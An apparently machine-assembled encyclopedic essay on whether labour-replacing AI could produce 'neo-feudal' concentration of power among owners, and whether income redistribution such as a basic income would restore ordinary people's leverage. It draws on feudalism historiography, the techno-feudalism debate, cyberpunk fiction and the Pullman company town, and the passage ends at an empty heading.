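# Neo-feudal concentration of power in an AI economy, and whether redistribution addresses it

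## The argument and the terms it uses

Neo-feudal concentration of power is a possible outcome of advances in artificial intelligence (AI) in which a small group owns the machines that do nearly all the work and everyone else depends on that group's goodwill. Some economists, political theorists and AI researchers think AI able to replace most human labour would push societies towards this outcome. It is called neo-feudal because the owners would resemble medieval lords. Other writers compare it to cyberpunk, a genre of fiction in which companies often rule in place of governments.

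A common reply is that governments would tax the owners and pay everyone a basic income. That could end poverty and still leave most people with no way to make anyone listen to them. Someone whose work nobody wants cannot strike or take her skills elsewhere, and companies and governments may have little reason to care what she thinks. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), an essay series, describes the best outcome it foresees by default as a richer, more unequal and far more static Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone there would have a great standard of living, but people without much capital would have no chance of affecting the wider world. Anyone powerful would owe their power to something that they, or someone close to them, did before AI took over.

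The AI researcher Paul Christiano anticipated the argument in *Machine intelligence and capital*, which claims that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI arrives may have very long-lasting consequences. *The benevolence of the butcher*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong by April 2023, develops the argument more fully. Its title comes from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not their kindness. Under industrial capitalism, an owner who wants to get rich needs workers, and does better if they can read and can afford to buy things. The post then describes a world in which about 10,000 people own all of the AI and the robots, and could trade among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. A basic income in that world would be a gift, because nobody outside the group would have any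 bargaining power. Strikes would not work because the owners would not need human labour, and a revolt would face a robot army that never changes sides.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives an economist's version of the argument and presents it as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. Owners and rulers have always needed other people's labour and skill, which gave them an interest in public education, public health and tolerable relations with workers. AI and robots could end that need. Drago and Laine similarly argue that "powerful actors", meaning states, companies and bureaucracies, look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten these actors' hold on power. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, shares the worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he treats it as a separate problem from job loss and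 from inequality as such, and argues that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole.

### Basic terms

*Labour-replacing AI* is AI, together with robots, that does nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people. By Drago and Laine's definition, human work would have at most a trivial market value for the vast majority of tasks that people now earn wages for. People could still do the tasks, but nobody would pay them much for it. Many authors use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "transformative AI" for roughly the same thing, though AGI usually describes what a system can do, while this report is concerned with the effect on demand for human work.

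*Capital* means productive things other than human work, such as machines, data centres, software and land, as well as financial claims on them, such as company shares.

All income in an economy goes either to people for their work (the *labour share*) or to owners for what they own (the *capital share*). *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, puts the long-run labour share at about 60 percent and describes it as surprising that the share stayed near that level through the Industrial Revolution and all the automation since.

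The labour share says nothing about how many owners there are. To measure how unevenly people share something, economists use the *Gini coefficient*, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. For $n$ people with amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an average of $\mu$, it is

$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\mu}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|,$$

that is, the average gap between two people drawn at random, divided by twice the average amount. (In a small group the maximum falls slightly short of 1. It is 0.99 for 100 people.)

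A *transfer* is money or services that a government gives people without getting work in return. Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash transfer to everyone. *Leverage* is the ability to get better terms because refusing to cooperate would hurt the other side. For example, a nurse has leverage over a hospital that cannot easily replace her.

### Income, wealth and power

Discussions of AI and inequality often treat income, wealth and power as the same thing. Income is what a person receives over a period, wealth is what a person owns, and power is the ability to make decisions that other people have to live with. Sources of power include leverage, votes and command of an army.

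An imaginary island shows that the three can vary separately. It has 100 inhabitants and one automated plant that makes everything they use. Ana owns the plant, keeps all of its output and makes the island's laws alone. The Gini coefficient is 0.99 for both income and wealth.

- **Income changes.** Ana decrees that half of the output will go out in equal payments to all 100 islanders. The Gini coefficient for income falls to about 0.5. Ana still owns the whole plant, so the coefficient for wealth stays at 0.99, and Ana still makes the laws.
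- **Wealth changes.** Ana stops the payments and instead gives each of the other 99 islanders a non-voting share of 0.5 percent of the plant. The dividend on each share equals the old payment, so nobody's income moves. The Gini coefficient for wealth falls to about 0.5. Ana makes the laws as before.
- **Power changes.** A new charter gives every islander one vote on the laws and on what the plant may do. Nobody's income or shareholding changes, but Ana now has to win a majority.

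In real economies, wealth produces income, and both can buy influence, so the three tend to move together. Much of the disagreement is about how closely. *The benevolence of the butcher* makes the island's point about a proposal by Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, to pool shares in AI companies and pay Americans an income from them. The post objects that "ultimately shares are just pieces of paper" if a handful of people control access to the AI. It suggests instead giving every citizen some actual control, such as one piece of a cryptographic key required for every order to the AI.

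Some formal models define power as a kind of income. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, proposes a "power shift" index,

$$S = \frac{w_{AGI}L_{AGI} + r_{K_{AGI}}K_{AGI}}{Y},$$

where the top line adds the earnings of AI labour to the earnings of AI capital and $Y$ is total income. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the fraction of all labour income that goes to humans. Both quantities are income shares. Neither would register the new charter on Ana's island, because the charter leaves every income where it was.

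### The five premises

With these distinctions the argument takes the following form.

1. AI replaces most labour, so income moves from workers to the owners of capital.
2. A few people own most of that capital and hold the power it buys.
3. Workers lose their leverage over employers.
4. People lose their leverage over governments.
5. Transfers raise what people can consume without restoring their leverage.

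The conclusion is that redistribution of income alone leaves the concentration of power in place.

Premise 1 is a forecast about technology and wages. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) gives a strong version, in which AI will be able to automate every essential task in the economy and wages will gradually stop being people's main source of income. Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and the economist Anton Korinek's view that labour itself might become optional for the economy if the quest for AGI succeeds. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), many economists expect AI to resemble earlier technologies, which destroyed some jobs and created others, while many AI researchers expect a rapid substitution that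 ends in mass unemployment. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at the Bank of America Institute already see labour income falling as a share of US output, but the shift forecast in premise 1 is far larger.

Premise 2 combines a forecast about who will own the capital with a claim that existing laws and customs let wealth buy power. Amodei thinks AI companies and their suppliers could plausibly be worth about $30 trillion, with personal fortunes well into the trillions. But automation alone does not determine who benefits from it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which AI replaces all human labour, and uses a separate parameter, $\lambda$, for who benefits from the AI's work. When $\lambda = 0$, everyone receives the same amount of AI labour regardless of wealth, but when $\lambda$ is above zero, the wealthy receive disproportionately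 more, and their share grows as $\lambda$ rises. Someone can therefore fully accept premise 1 and still reject premise 2.

Premises 3 and 4 are claims about why institutions now treat people decently and what happens when those reasons go away. The reason given for employers is competition for scarce workers. Drago and Laine cite technology companies that badly needed programmers and so served them free meals and did their laundry. The reason given for governments is that they depend on the population for taxes, soldiers and order. Tech Policy Press' *When we are no longer needed* presents the history of the vote as a series of grudging calculations by elites who needed the wider public for growth and war, and who feared unrest.

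Premise 4 can hold even if the AI industry stays competitive. Carvalho considers the possibility that advanced AI is cheap to build and run anywhere, so that no AI company has much market power. The owners of capital could still buy machine labour instead of human labour, and would still have no material interest in the population's health or skills.

Premise 5 is conceptual, since it rests on what the words "transfer" and "leverage" mean. A worker has leverage because her employer loses some output if she stays at home, whereas a citizen who turns down her basic income saves the government money. The payment gives her money to spend, but even doubling it would not give her anything to withhold.

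This objection is separate from the doubt, which comes from premise 4, that governments would pay a basic income at all. Carvalho expects elites to have no incentive to support a UBI, and Drago and Laine fear that a state which taxed its AI companies to fund one would fall behind its rivals. Premise 5 concerns the more hopeful case, in which governments pay a generous income every month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for instance, Amodei suggests that taxes on the relevant companies, or a higher tax on capital gains, could finance a UBI if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. The essay also mentions universal capital accounts as another option. The argument's conclusion applies more directly to a UBI than to these accounts, because it concerns only the redistribution of income and leaves open what redistributing ownership or control might do.

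The argument fails if any one of its steps fails. If employers still need enough human work, people can still use strikes as leverage. If ownership of AI is broad, there is no small group of owners to fear. If voters can govern the owners without being economically useful to them, people can lose their jobs without losing political power. Christiano took this last position in a reply to *The benevolence of the butcher*, agreeing that human labour will have no real economic value in the long run but denying that citizens would then depend on anyone's benevolence. Christiano pointed out that states collect taxes by threat of force and that voters in a democracy keep formal power over the state.

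## What "feudal" means, and whether it fits

People first used "feudal" in this argument to mean living at someone else's mercy. Medieval historians use the word for several different things, and some prefer to avoid it. The comparison with AI can show different things depending on which meaning a writer intends.

### What historians mean by it

*The Tyranny of a Construct* (Brown, 1974) compares the main definitions of feudalism. The Belgian historian François-Louis Ganshof favoured a narrow, legal definition, in which one free man, the *vassal*, owes obedience and service, mostly in war, to another, the *lord*. In return, the lord owes the vassal protection and upkeep, usually provided by granting him land, a *fief*. This definition leaves out peasants, who made up most of the population, and would also leave out people living on a basic income.

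The French historian Marc Bloch used "feudalism" to describe a whole society. Its features included a subject peasantry, a dominant class of specialised warriors, grants of land instead of salaries, ties of obedience and protection between one man and another, and authority split among many holders. The American historian Joseph Strayer focused mainly on government, and in 1965 named "public power in private hands" as one of feudalism's basic characteristics.

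Marxists use "feudal" to describe a way of organising production. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, explains in a 2022 essay for New Left Review that peasants in this model had their own tools and animals and could feed themselves. They did not live on wages, so a lord could not make them work for him by threatening to stop their pay. Instead, he took part of what they produced by appealing to custom or law, and could use violence if that failed. This is usually called *extra-economic coercion*, which means taking a surplus from producers by force, law or status rather than through market exchange. A factory worker has no land to live off, so she has to find an employer, and employers don't need to use force to get her to work.

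The two traditions also disagree about the opposite of feudalism. For Marxists, as Morozov notes, the opposite of the feudal peasant is the wage worker. For most other historians, it is the citizen of a modern state, who has rights that a powerful neighbour cannot ignore. The argument about AI is mostly about losing the citizen's position. Its conclusion concerns power, so showing that the economy was still capitalist would not refute it.

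Brown wanted historians to stop treating feudalism as something that had existed. Lawyers and antiquaries had put the concept together from the seventeenth century onwards, and scholars who expected to find it tended to overlook evidence that did not fit. One example comes from Georges Duby's study of the Mâconnais, a district of Burgundy in the region where many scholars placed classic feudalism. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, private lords there ran the courts, but most land was free of any lord. In the thirteenth century, most land was tied to a lord, but kings and princes had by then recovered their authority. Private lords' control of the courts and the tying of land to lords, both often central to definitions of feudalism, therefore prevailed at different times.

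Susan Reynolds's *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994) examined the printed sources for much of western Europe and concluded that the scribes who wrote of "fiefs" often had no fixed legal category in mind. Professional lawyers later created most of the tidy law of fiefs. In Cheyette and Hyams' *Two Reviews of Susan Reynolds*, the medievalist Fred Cheyette takes the argument seriously but thinks Reynolds read some texts too fast. He points out that documents tying loyalty to property are not hard to find in the eleventh and twelfth centuries.

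*Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy*, a Broadstreet post by an economic historian, still defends "feudalism" as a name for the system of government in Europe between about 1000 and 1300. It draws on work by Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney, who argue that kings who could not pay an army out of taxes had to get troops from landholders, which made the landholders stronger. From about the tenth century, European rulers also began to stay on the throne longer than rulers in the Islamic world.

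If the features of feudalism did not reliably occur together in the Mâconnais region of medieval Burgundy, finding one of them in Silicon Valley is no evidence that the others will follow. A modern comparison therefore has to assess each feature separately, against criteria set beforehand.

| Feature | In the medieval model | What would count today |
|---|---|---|
| Extra-economic coercion | A lord takes part of the harvest by law or force | Someone collects a payment that the payer would refuse if law or force did not back it |
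| Public authority in private hands | A lord holds the court that judges his own peasants | A company makes and enforces rules, and nobody can appeal to a public court |
| Ties to a lord | A serf may not leave the estate | Leaving is illegal, or so costly that few people do it |
| Inherited rank | Birth decides who is a lord and who is a serf | Owners pass on their position and outsiders cannot reach it |
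| Mutual obligation | A lord owes protection and a vassal owes service | The stronger party has duties that it cannot cancel |

### The techno-feudalism debate

The modern comparison to feudalism predates the current worry about AI. In 2010, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier wrote about the lords and peasants of the internet. The political theorist Jodi Dean recalls in an essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books that even Morozov, now a leading critic of the idea, once called the power of the big technology companies a "hyper-modern form of feudalism".

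The economist Yanis Varoufakis gave the idea its most popular form in the 2023 book *Technofeudalism*. In an ordinary market, firms profit by selling goods for more than they cost to produce. Varoufakis argues that the owners of large platforms instead collect "cloud rent", a cut of other people's sales that they can demand because they own the place where buyers and sellers meet. Manufacturers still make profits, but they have to hand over part of them to reach their customers. Varoufakis concludes that rent has replaced profit as the force that drives the system, and that the result is no longer capitalism.

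The French economist Cédric Durand, author of *Techno-féodalisme* (2020), makes a more limited claim. *Scouting capital's frontiers* (Durand, 2022) starts from the medievalist Guy Bois's definition of the feudal economy as small-scale individual production plus a levy that lords collected by political means. Durand agrees that small-scale production has not come back, since almost everything people use now depends on the work of thousands of strangers, but thinks the levy has returned. A search engine or marketplace gets better as more people use it, so the largest one becomes hard to avoid, and what its owner charges resembles a road toll more than a price. Durand calls the underlying logic predation. Companies invest to bring more of social life under their control, then charge for access to it.

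*Capital's Grave* (Dean, 2025) gives a broader account, in which private bodies take over pieces of the state's authority. Landlords, financiers and platform owners become the new lords, and a huge class of servants works for the well-off as drivers, cleaners and carers. In the hinterlands outside the prosperous cities, people get by on warehouse, call-centre and fast-food jobs. Dean also describes a psychological feature, a constant anxiety that catastrophe is close. Dean's earlier essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books compares digital platforms to the lord's watermill, where peasants had to pay to have their grain ground.

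Dean's account of work contradicts premise 1, the claim that AI replaces most labour. Her servant class grows because machines are bad at tasks such as changing a baby or lifting an elderly person out of bed, and people who have lost every other job will do this work for low pay. The Los Angeles Review of Books essay presents this as a reason for some hope, since the rich depend on nurses, cleaners and warehouse staff, who can go on strike, but labour-replacing AI would take that power away.

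On the right, the American urbanist Joel Kotkin published *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* in 2020. Kotkin worries about the decline of the property-owning middle class and blames an alliance of technology and finance. *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (spiked, October 2026) applies Kotkin's idea to AI. It likens the heads of technology companies to the barons who confronted King John at Runnymede, and elected leaders to the king. Part of the evidence is that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each "worth more" than Italy or Brazil. This seems to compare a company's stock market value with a country's annual output, which is a poor guide to which of them could force the other to do anything. The essay also quotes a former head of a San Francisco Bay Area business group, who thinks chief executives go along with their staff's politics because they "fear their employees". If that is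 true, those employees still have leverage.

Kotkin also reports, in *Gavin Newsom's American Dystopia*, that the researcher Gregory Ferenstein interviewed 147 founders of digital companies and found little interest in spreading property ownership. In Kotkin's summary, the founders preferred redistribution that would give most people enough to subsist. Kotkin is hostile to these founders and the finding is second-hand, but it would make sense that owners would rather pay people than share control with them.

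### Is it just capitalism?

Morozov thinks these writers have mistaken ordinary capitalism for something new. The disagreement goes back to a 1970s debate among Marxist historians about where capitalism came from. Robert Brenner argued that capitalism runs on competition. Owners must keep cutting costs or go out of business, so they innovate, and people without land must take the jobs on offer. He thought conquest and slavery happened alongside this but did not explain why productivity kept rising. Immanuel Wallerstein looked at the world as a whole and argued that rich regions had drawn wealth from poor ones from the start, often by force.

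An English cotton mill that bought its cotton from slave plantations shows the difference. For Brenner, the mill was capitalist because it had to compete and because its workers had no other way to make a living. The plantation may have helped the mill's owner, but it did not make the mill capitalist. For Wallerstein, the mill and the plantation belonged to one capitalist system.

Much of the argument about the present depends on the same choice. If companies are getting rich on fees, monopolies and political favours, a follower of Brenner has some reason to think capitalism is turning into something else, while a follower of Wallerstein can answer that companies have always done this. Morozov sides largely with Wallerstein. To that extent, the disagreement is about how to define capitalism, and new facts about Google or Amazon could not resolve it.

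But Morozov also objects on factual grounds that technology companies do not behave like idle landlords. Google's parent, Alphabet, raised its research and development spending from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed more than a million people. Morozov explains Google's fortune by comparing it with Spotify, which pays record labels for the music it streams and lost $810 million in 2020. Google pays no such fee to the websites it indexes, and Alphabet earned $41 billion that year. In his view, Google is a manufacturer with very cheap raw materials. It makes search results and sells advertisers access to the people who read them.

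Morozov gives the example of an automated car wash, which employs nobody but which few people would call feudal. In Marx's theory, all profit ultimately comes from the unpaid part of workers' labour, so a firm without workers must draw its profit from workers elsewhere in the economy. That is plausible for one car wash, but if AI did nearly all the work, there would be hardly any workers elsewhere, and the theory could not explain the owners' income. Morozov's case for keeping the word "capitalism" is therefore stronger for the present economy than for the one the AI argument predicts.

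In 2022, Durand accepted part of this argument, agreeing that the threat of being displaced forces leading companies to invest. Facebook, for example, displaced MySpace, which was the most visited website in the United States in 2006. *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (Durand, 2025) answers a newer article by Morozov, who points to price wars between AI services and to the $320 billion that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. Morozov also compares cloud computing to the industrial machinery that Siemens sells, which other companies buy because they need it to make things.

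Durand replies that feudal lords competed too, with castles, wars and lavish parties. Durand judges this spending by what it does for everyone else, and the figures look bad. Net private investment in the euro area, Britain and the United States collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis and has not recovered, and productivity growth has been slowing since the mid-1990s. Durand thinks one reason is the "digital tribute" other firms have to pay.

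This evidence is weak. Durand concedes that inequality, finance and government policy also affect investment, and a falling line on a chart cannot show how much each contributed. The figures end in 2024, too early to show the effect of the spending planned for 2025. A more fundamental problem is that Durand wrote in 2022 that a return to feudalism would require a general retreat from production, while Drago and Laine expect AI to make society richer. If labour-replacing AI caused output to soar, Durand's economic reason for using the word "feudal" would no longer apply at the point when ordinary people were most dependent on the owners.

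### Trying the features on two businesses

A woman who sells kitchenware through Amazon pays a much larger company for something she would struggle to do without. So does a ten-person firm whose only product is a contract-checking tool built on one AI company's model.

**Extra-economic coercion** fits poorly. The kitchenware seller pays Amazon's fees because that is where the customers are, and if she closes her account, nobody will force her to keep paying. The AI supplier likewise charges for use, and the firm pays because it makes money from the tool. Both of the larger companies benefit from patents, copyrights and contracts, which are worthless unless a state enforces them, but every business relies on that kind of law. Dean gives a much clearer example of extra-economic coercion in the Los Angeles Review of Books. In Ferguson, Missouri, the police had instructions to make arrests and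 issue citations to raise money, and the city government, in the role of the lord, took millions of dollars from its low-income Black residents.

**Private authority** fits better. Amazon writes the rules for its marketplace, settles disputes between buyers and sellers, and can suspend the kitchenware seller's account, which may be her whole livelihood. The AI supplier's terms of use determine what the contract tool may do. Dean's reply to Morozov, also in New Left Review, adds that compulsory arbitration and confidentiality agreements keep many disputes out of public courts. But companies hold this authority only as long as states let them. In February 2021, a court in London rejected Uber's claim that its drivers were independent contractors.

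In the United States, Durand sees companies moving into the work of government. Examples include contracts that give the software company Palantir sway over government data, technology executives who advise the army without leaving their jobs, and plans by Amazon and Walmart for their own currencies. In China, by contrast, the Communist Party has kept technology companies under control. The two countries have similar technology but very different relations between companies and the state, so a forecast of private rule must partly be a forecast about politics.

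**Ties to a lord** are a matter of degree. The law could stop a serf from leaving an estate, whereas a seller can legally leave Amazon but loses her reviews and her place in the search results. Dean's reply describes a tighter bond for Uber drivers, many of whom borrow money to buy a car and then have to keep driving to pay off the loan. An unhappy driver of a traditional cab could look for another job.

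The contract-checking firm is tied to its supplier by the cost of switching. Suppose moving to another AI company's model would cost $60,000 in rewriting and testing. The current supplier can then overcharge the firm by up to $60,000 in total before leaving becomes worthwhile. If moving cost only $5,000, the supplier could overcharge it far less. The price wars that Morozov mentions suggest that AI companies still have to worry about customers leaving. The tie would become much stronger if only one supplier were left, or if all of them imposed the same terms.

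**Inherited rank** hardly fits so far. Nobody is born an Amazon seller, and some of the largest technology companies were start-ups a few decades ago. The comparison works better as a prediction, because owners of AI could pass on their shares as medieval lords could pass on their land. That would help to fix everyone's rank in the static society that Drago and Laine fear.

**Mutual obligation** is the feudal feature most clearly missing from modern companies. In Ganshof's account, a lord had to protect and support his vassal. Amazon does not have to support a seller whose business is failing, and the AI supplier can withdraw the model behind the contract tool after giving any notice its contract requires. Dean points out that Uber drivers have no guaranteed hours, paid leave or health benefits. A basic income would restore the duty of support, but the government would bear that duty instead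 of the owners, and people would owe no service in return.

### What the comparison adds and what it leaves out

The comparison illustrates the difference between income and power, since a serf with a kind lord and a good harvest was still under the lord's power. It also names a change in which people depend less on general laws and more on the decisions of whoever runs the system they use. The French legal theorist Alain Supiot, whose work Morozov praises, uses feudal law in this limited way, contrasting government by law with government by personal ties without claiming that the Middle Ages are coming back.

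Talk of lords and private domains can also make states look weaker than they are. Morozov complains that theories of techno-feudalism leave out the American government's part in building Silicon Valley, including through military spending and surveillance. A state that used AI to police its population could leave them just as powerless as a group of private owners could, but Bloch's picture of authority split among many lords would describe such a state poorly.

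People who use the label also disagree widely about what to do. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books essay, Kotkin would deregulate and subsidise industries that employ many people, such as construction, oil and car-making. Dean rejects any compromise with capitalism and dismisses UBI as a "survivalist" measure that in cities would give tenants barely enough to pay their landlords. Calling the problem feudal does not help to choose between these positions. It can also mislead readers about how secure ordinary people would be, because lords needed their peasants' work, whereas the owners of labour-replacing AI might not need anyone's.

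## Cyberpunk and other pictures of rule by companies

The other common comparison is with cyberpunk. New America's *We're on the Brink of Cyberpunk* (2020) describes it as a genre of vast corporate power and acute personal deprivation, in which the police survive but most other public services are gone. As a forecast, cyberpunk combines four claims: companies govern, states are weak, technology is advanced and most people are poor. One can come true without the others. For example, the rich, static Norway that Drago and Laine foresee has advanced technology without the poverty, and a police state that ran on AI would have a strong government.

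### What the novels describe

William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) follows Case, a hacker whose former employers damaged his nervous system because he stole from them. His next employer pays surgeons to repair the damage and to plant slowly dissolving sacs of poison in his arteries, which will cripple him again unless he finishes the job in time. Multinational companies hold most of the power in the novel's world. As New America points out, the characters deal with government only through past military service or through laws built into computer code.

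States are more visible in Bruce Sterling's *Islands in the Net* (1988), though New America describes its companies as making states do what they want or working around them. The heroine works for a multinational whose staff elect its leaders, so a powerful company need not be run as a dictatorship. In Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992), the US government has shrunk to one organisation among many. Private suburbs have their own laws and guards, and the Mafia delivers pizza. The hero, a brilliant programmer, lives in a storage unit and is one of the Mafia's drivers when the book begins.

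The people in these books have terrible jobs, but someone wants their work. Case's employer pays for an expensive operation so that he can work again. The villain of *Snow Crash*, a cable television monopolist, hates that programmers take the company's information home in their heads every night. An owner of labour-replacing AI would not have that problem. In the film *Alita: Battle Angel* (2019), even the rich, who live in a floating city, need the people below for their organs, which are harvested and sent up to them.

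Novels are not evidence about the future, but New America takes these ones seriously because their authors were extrapolating from the politics of the 1980s, when leaders on both sides of the Atlantic set out to shrink the state. It gives the example of the Texas grocery chain H-E-B, which activated its emergency operations centre on March 4, 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The state did not issue a stay-at-home order until March 31, but a grocery chain could not have issued that order. If New America is right that weak government was a political choice, better machines alone would not produce a cyberpunk world.

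### A town that a company owned

New America also notes that the conventions of cyberpunk fit the late nineteenth century remarkably well. Some American employers of that period ran towns. The best known is Pullman, which George Pullman built south of Chicago in the early 1880s for the workers who made his railway sleeping cars.

The company owned the houses, the shops, the library, the theatre and the church building. The houses were solid brick, with gas and running water, and better than most workers could find in Chicago. But the company would not sell them, and its leases let it evict tenants with ten days' notice. After visiting the town, the economist Richard Ely called it "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism" in 1885.

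Pullman's workers were legally free to quit and leave for Chicago, and many lived in neighbouring suburbs. But a tenant who lost his job could soon lose his house too, and workers complained that the company favoured its own tenants when work was short. The company set both wages and rents. After the financial panic of 1893, it cut wages by about a quarter but did not lower rents. A man who had earned $40 a month and paid $14 in rent would have had $26 left before the cut and $16 after it, a drop of 38 percent.

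The workers went on strike in May 1894. Members of the American Railway Union then refused to handle trains with Pullman cars, which stopped much of the rail traffic west of Chicago. The federal government got a court order against the union and sent in troops, and the strike collapsed that summer. Four years later, the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled that the company's charter did not allow it to own a town, and the company sold the houses over the following decade.

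Pullman's workers had leverage because they could make a refusal to work very expensive, but they lost when the federal government sided with the employer. A state court, the kind of institution that cyberpunk leaves out, finally ended the company's rule over the town. Labour-replacing AI would take away the leverage of a strike, but whether the courts would still be able and willing to act is a separate question.

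### Exploited, dependent or unneeded

Ordinary people can relate to the powerful in at least three ways. They are *exploited* if the powerful want their work and can get it on bad terms. They are *dependent* if they live on what the powerful choose to give them. They are *unneeded* if the powerful gain nothing from having them around.

A carpenter at Pullman in 1893 was exploited. The company needed carpenters to make sleeping cars, so it lost money when they stayed at home. Suppose the company had then automated the work, let him keep his house and paid him a generous allowance. He might have lived better than before, but he could not have gone on strike, and the company would have saved money by evicting him. He would have been both dependent on the company and unneeded by it. If the company had stopped the allowance, he would no longer have been dependent on it, but he would still have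 been unneeded.

The distinction between being exploited and being unneeded is old. In a New Yorker article about fears of AI, Kyle Chayka recalls that *The Communist Manifesto* placed a "lumpenproletariat" of outcasts below the workers. Factory owners lived off the workers' labour but had no use for people who could not get work. The economist Joan Robinson wrote in 1962, with poor countries in mind, that the misery of being exploited by capitalists is nothing compared with the misery of not being exploited at all.

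The familiar comparisons with feudalism and cyberpunk point to the wrong danger. Serfs and most cyberpunk characters suffer because someone exploits them for their labour. Labour-replacing AI would leave most people dependent or unneeded, so they might suffer because nobody wants their labour.

In his 2024 essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an early version of part of *The Intelligence Curse*, Rudolf Laine points out that feudal rulers gained by taking as much from peasants as they could without killing them. After labour-replacing AI, he expects people to be "less a resource to be mined and more just irrelevant", and thinks the incentives might be better than under feudalism. An irrelevant person is safe from forced labour, but still takes up land and uses energy, and has no protection if someone powerful wants that land or energy for something else.

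One objection to the idea of rule by companies is that owners would always need customers. *A Framework for Understanding the Convergence of Geopolitical Fragmentation* (2026) suggests that the rich could become the customers. The top 10 percent of US earners already account for about half of consumer spending, and in the paper's scenario an elite of 5 or 6 percent could keep the economy going by each spending five to ten times as much. That is speculation, but the objection has a simpler flaw. Suppose an owner pays $100 in tax, and the government gives it to a citizen who spends it in the owner's shop. The owner gets the $100 back but loses the goods, so owners have no need for customers whose only money comes from them.

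### Where the AI scenarios fall

**A fixed ruling caste.** In Laine's essay, most people live comfortably but depend on transfers and cannot change their position, because money would buy results far more reliably than it does now. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX achieved far more, because outstanding people are hard to find and hard to buy. By contrast, anyone who could pay for the computers could run copies of an outstanding AI researcher, so a talented newcomer without money would have no advantage over a rich incumbent.

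The rich might not rule this caste society. Laine writes that they would not necessarily have power over people, as long as liberal institutions stayed strong. They would decide what gets built and discovered, while an elected government might still make the laws. Ordinary people would then depend on a state in which they could vote, which is much better than depending on a company.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Laine, the blogger Scott Alexander thinks voters who now oppose wealth taxes would quite likely change their minds if immortal, unemployed plutocrats were lording it over them. He also doubts that the line between owners and dependants would stay sharp. If everyone received $50,000 a year and investments briefly grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of the first payment would have $25 million a year later. The big divide might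 then be between people who were alive in time to invest and people born afterwards. The example requires extraordinary growth and a payment large enough to save from, but it shows that a transfer can turn into ownership if the recipient can invest it on the same terms as the rich.

**Withdrawal into private households.** In Carvalho's worst case, most people are no longer needed. Today, a family that owns a car factory has to sell cars to pay for its food, clothes and servants. If robots were good enough, the family could convert the factory to make household robots, which would grow its food and do its housework on its own land. It would then need neither workers nor customers. Carvalho contrasts this with a feudal estate, where the lord lived among a steward, a marshal, a clerk, a butler, a butcher and a blacksmith, and was bound by custom to all of them.

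These families would rule their own estates, but they might not govern anyone else. A household that wants nothing from its neighbours has no reason to give them orders. If everybody else kept enough land, tools and energy, they could keep working for one another as they do now. The withdrawal would become a disaster if the families also took those resources, or if the public services their taxes paid for collapsed.

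Carvalho also describes a quite different way that power could become concentrated, in which governments protect and finance the leading AI companies until these merge with the intelligence agencies and the military. Managers and officials would rule together, and everyone else would depend on them. The rulers could punish a foreign country by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho compares this to a national strike, a form of pressure that workers would already have lost.

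The phrase **"permanent underclass"** spread through Silicon Valley in 2025 and 2026, partly as a joke, and people use it in at least two ways. *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* (格隆, 2026), from a Chinese finance channel, summarises a New York Times guest essay by Jasmine Sun, who interviewed engineers, researchers and founders. Many were deeply pessimistic about jobs in private but optimistic when recorded. They used the phrase to mean a future in which AI replaces human labour completely and everyone's class position freezes. The rich have superintelligent AI to earn money for them, and the rest live on welfare. This is Laine's scenario with lower payments, and the people at the bottom depend on them.

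IT之家's *硅谷知名风投A16z合伙人：AI不会制造“永久底层阶级”* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, uses a much weaker meaning. Its underclass consists of people who fell behind for good because they did not join a leading AI company or use the latest tools to advance their careers. They may have worse jobs, but they still have leverage. The report quotes Anish Acharya, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who calls the idea an absurd, dark fantasy. Acharya counts about 20 influential companies at each level of the AI industry and notes that employers are still hiring plenty of radiologists. Both points count against the weaker meaning, but they are little help in predicting what would happen once AI could do a radiologist's whole job for less. Acharya's firm also makes money from investing in the industry.

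Alexander later argued in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* that people who expect an underclass are worrying about a tiny range of outcomes between human extinction and plenty for all, and that they would be fine even then. He notes that Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, which might provide a moon for everybody in a future of privately owned galaxies. The example is a joke, but a very small share of an enormous fortune could keep everyone in comfort. People supported this way would still depend on the donor.

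These scenarios leave open whether legal owners or the people who give the AI its orders would hold more power. A commenter on the essay *On Owning Galaxies* quotes an ending of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, in which billionaires become trillionaires but always rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". Alexander suggests that the US government could ask AI companies to change their models' instructions so that in a conflict the AI obeys the government and not its parent company. Changing those few words might decide whether a state or a company rules, even if the company's ownership stayed the same.

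### Whether human ownership would last

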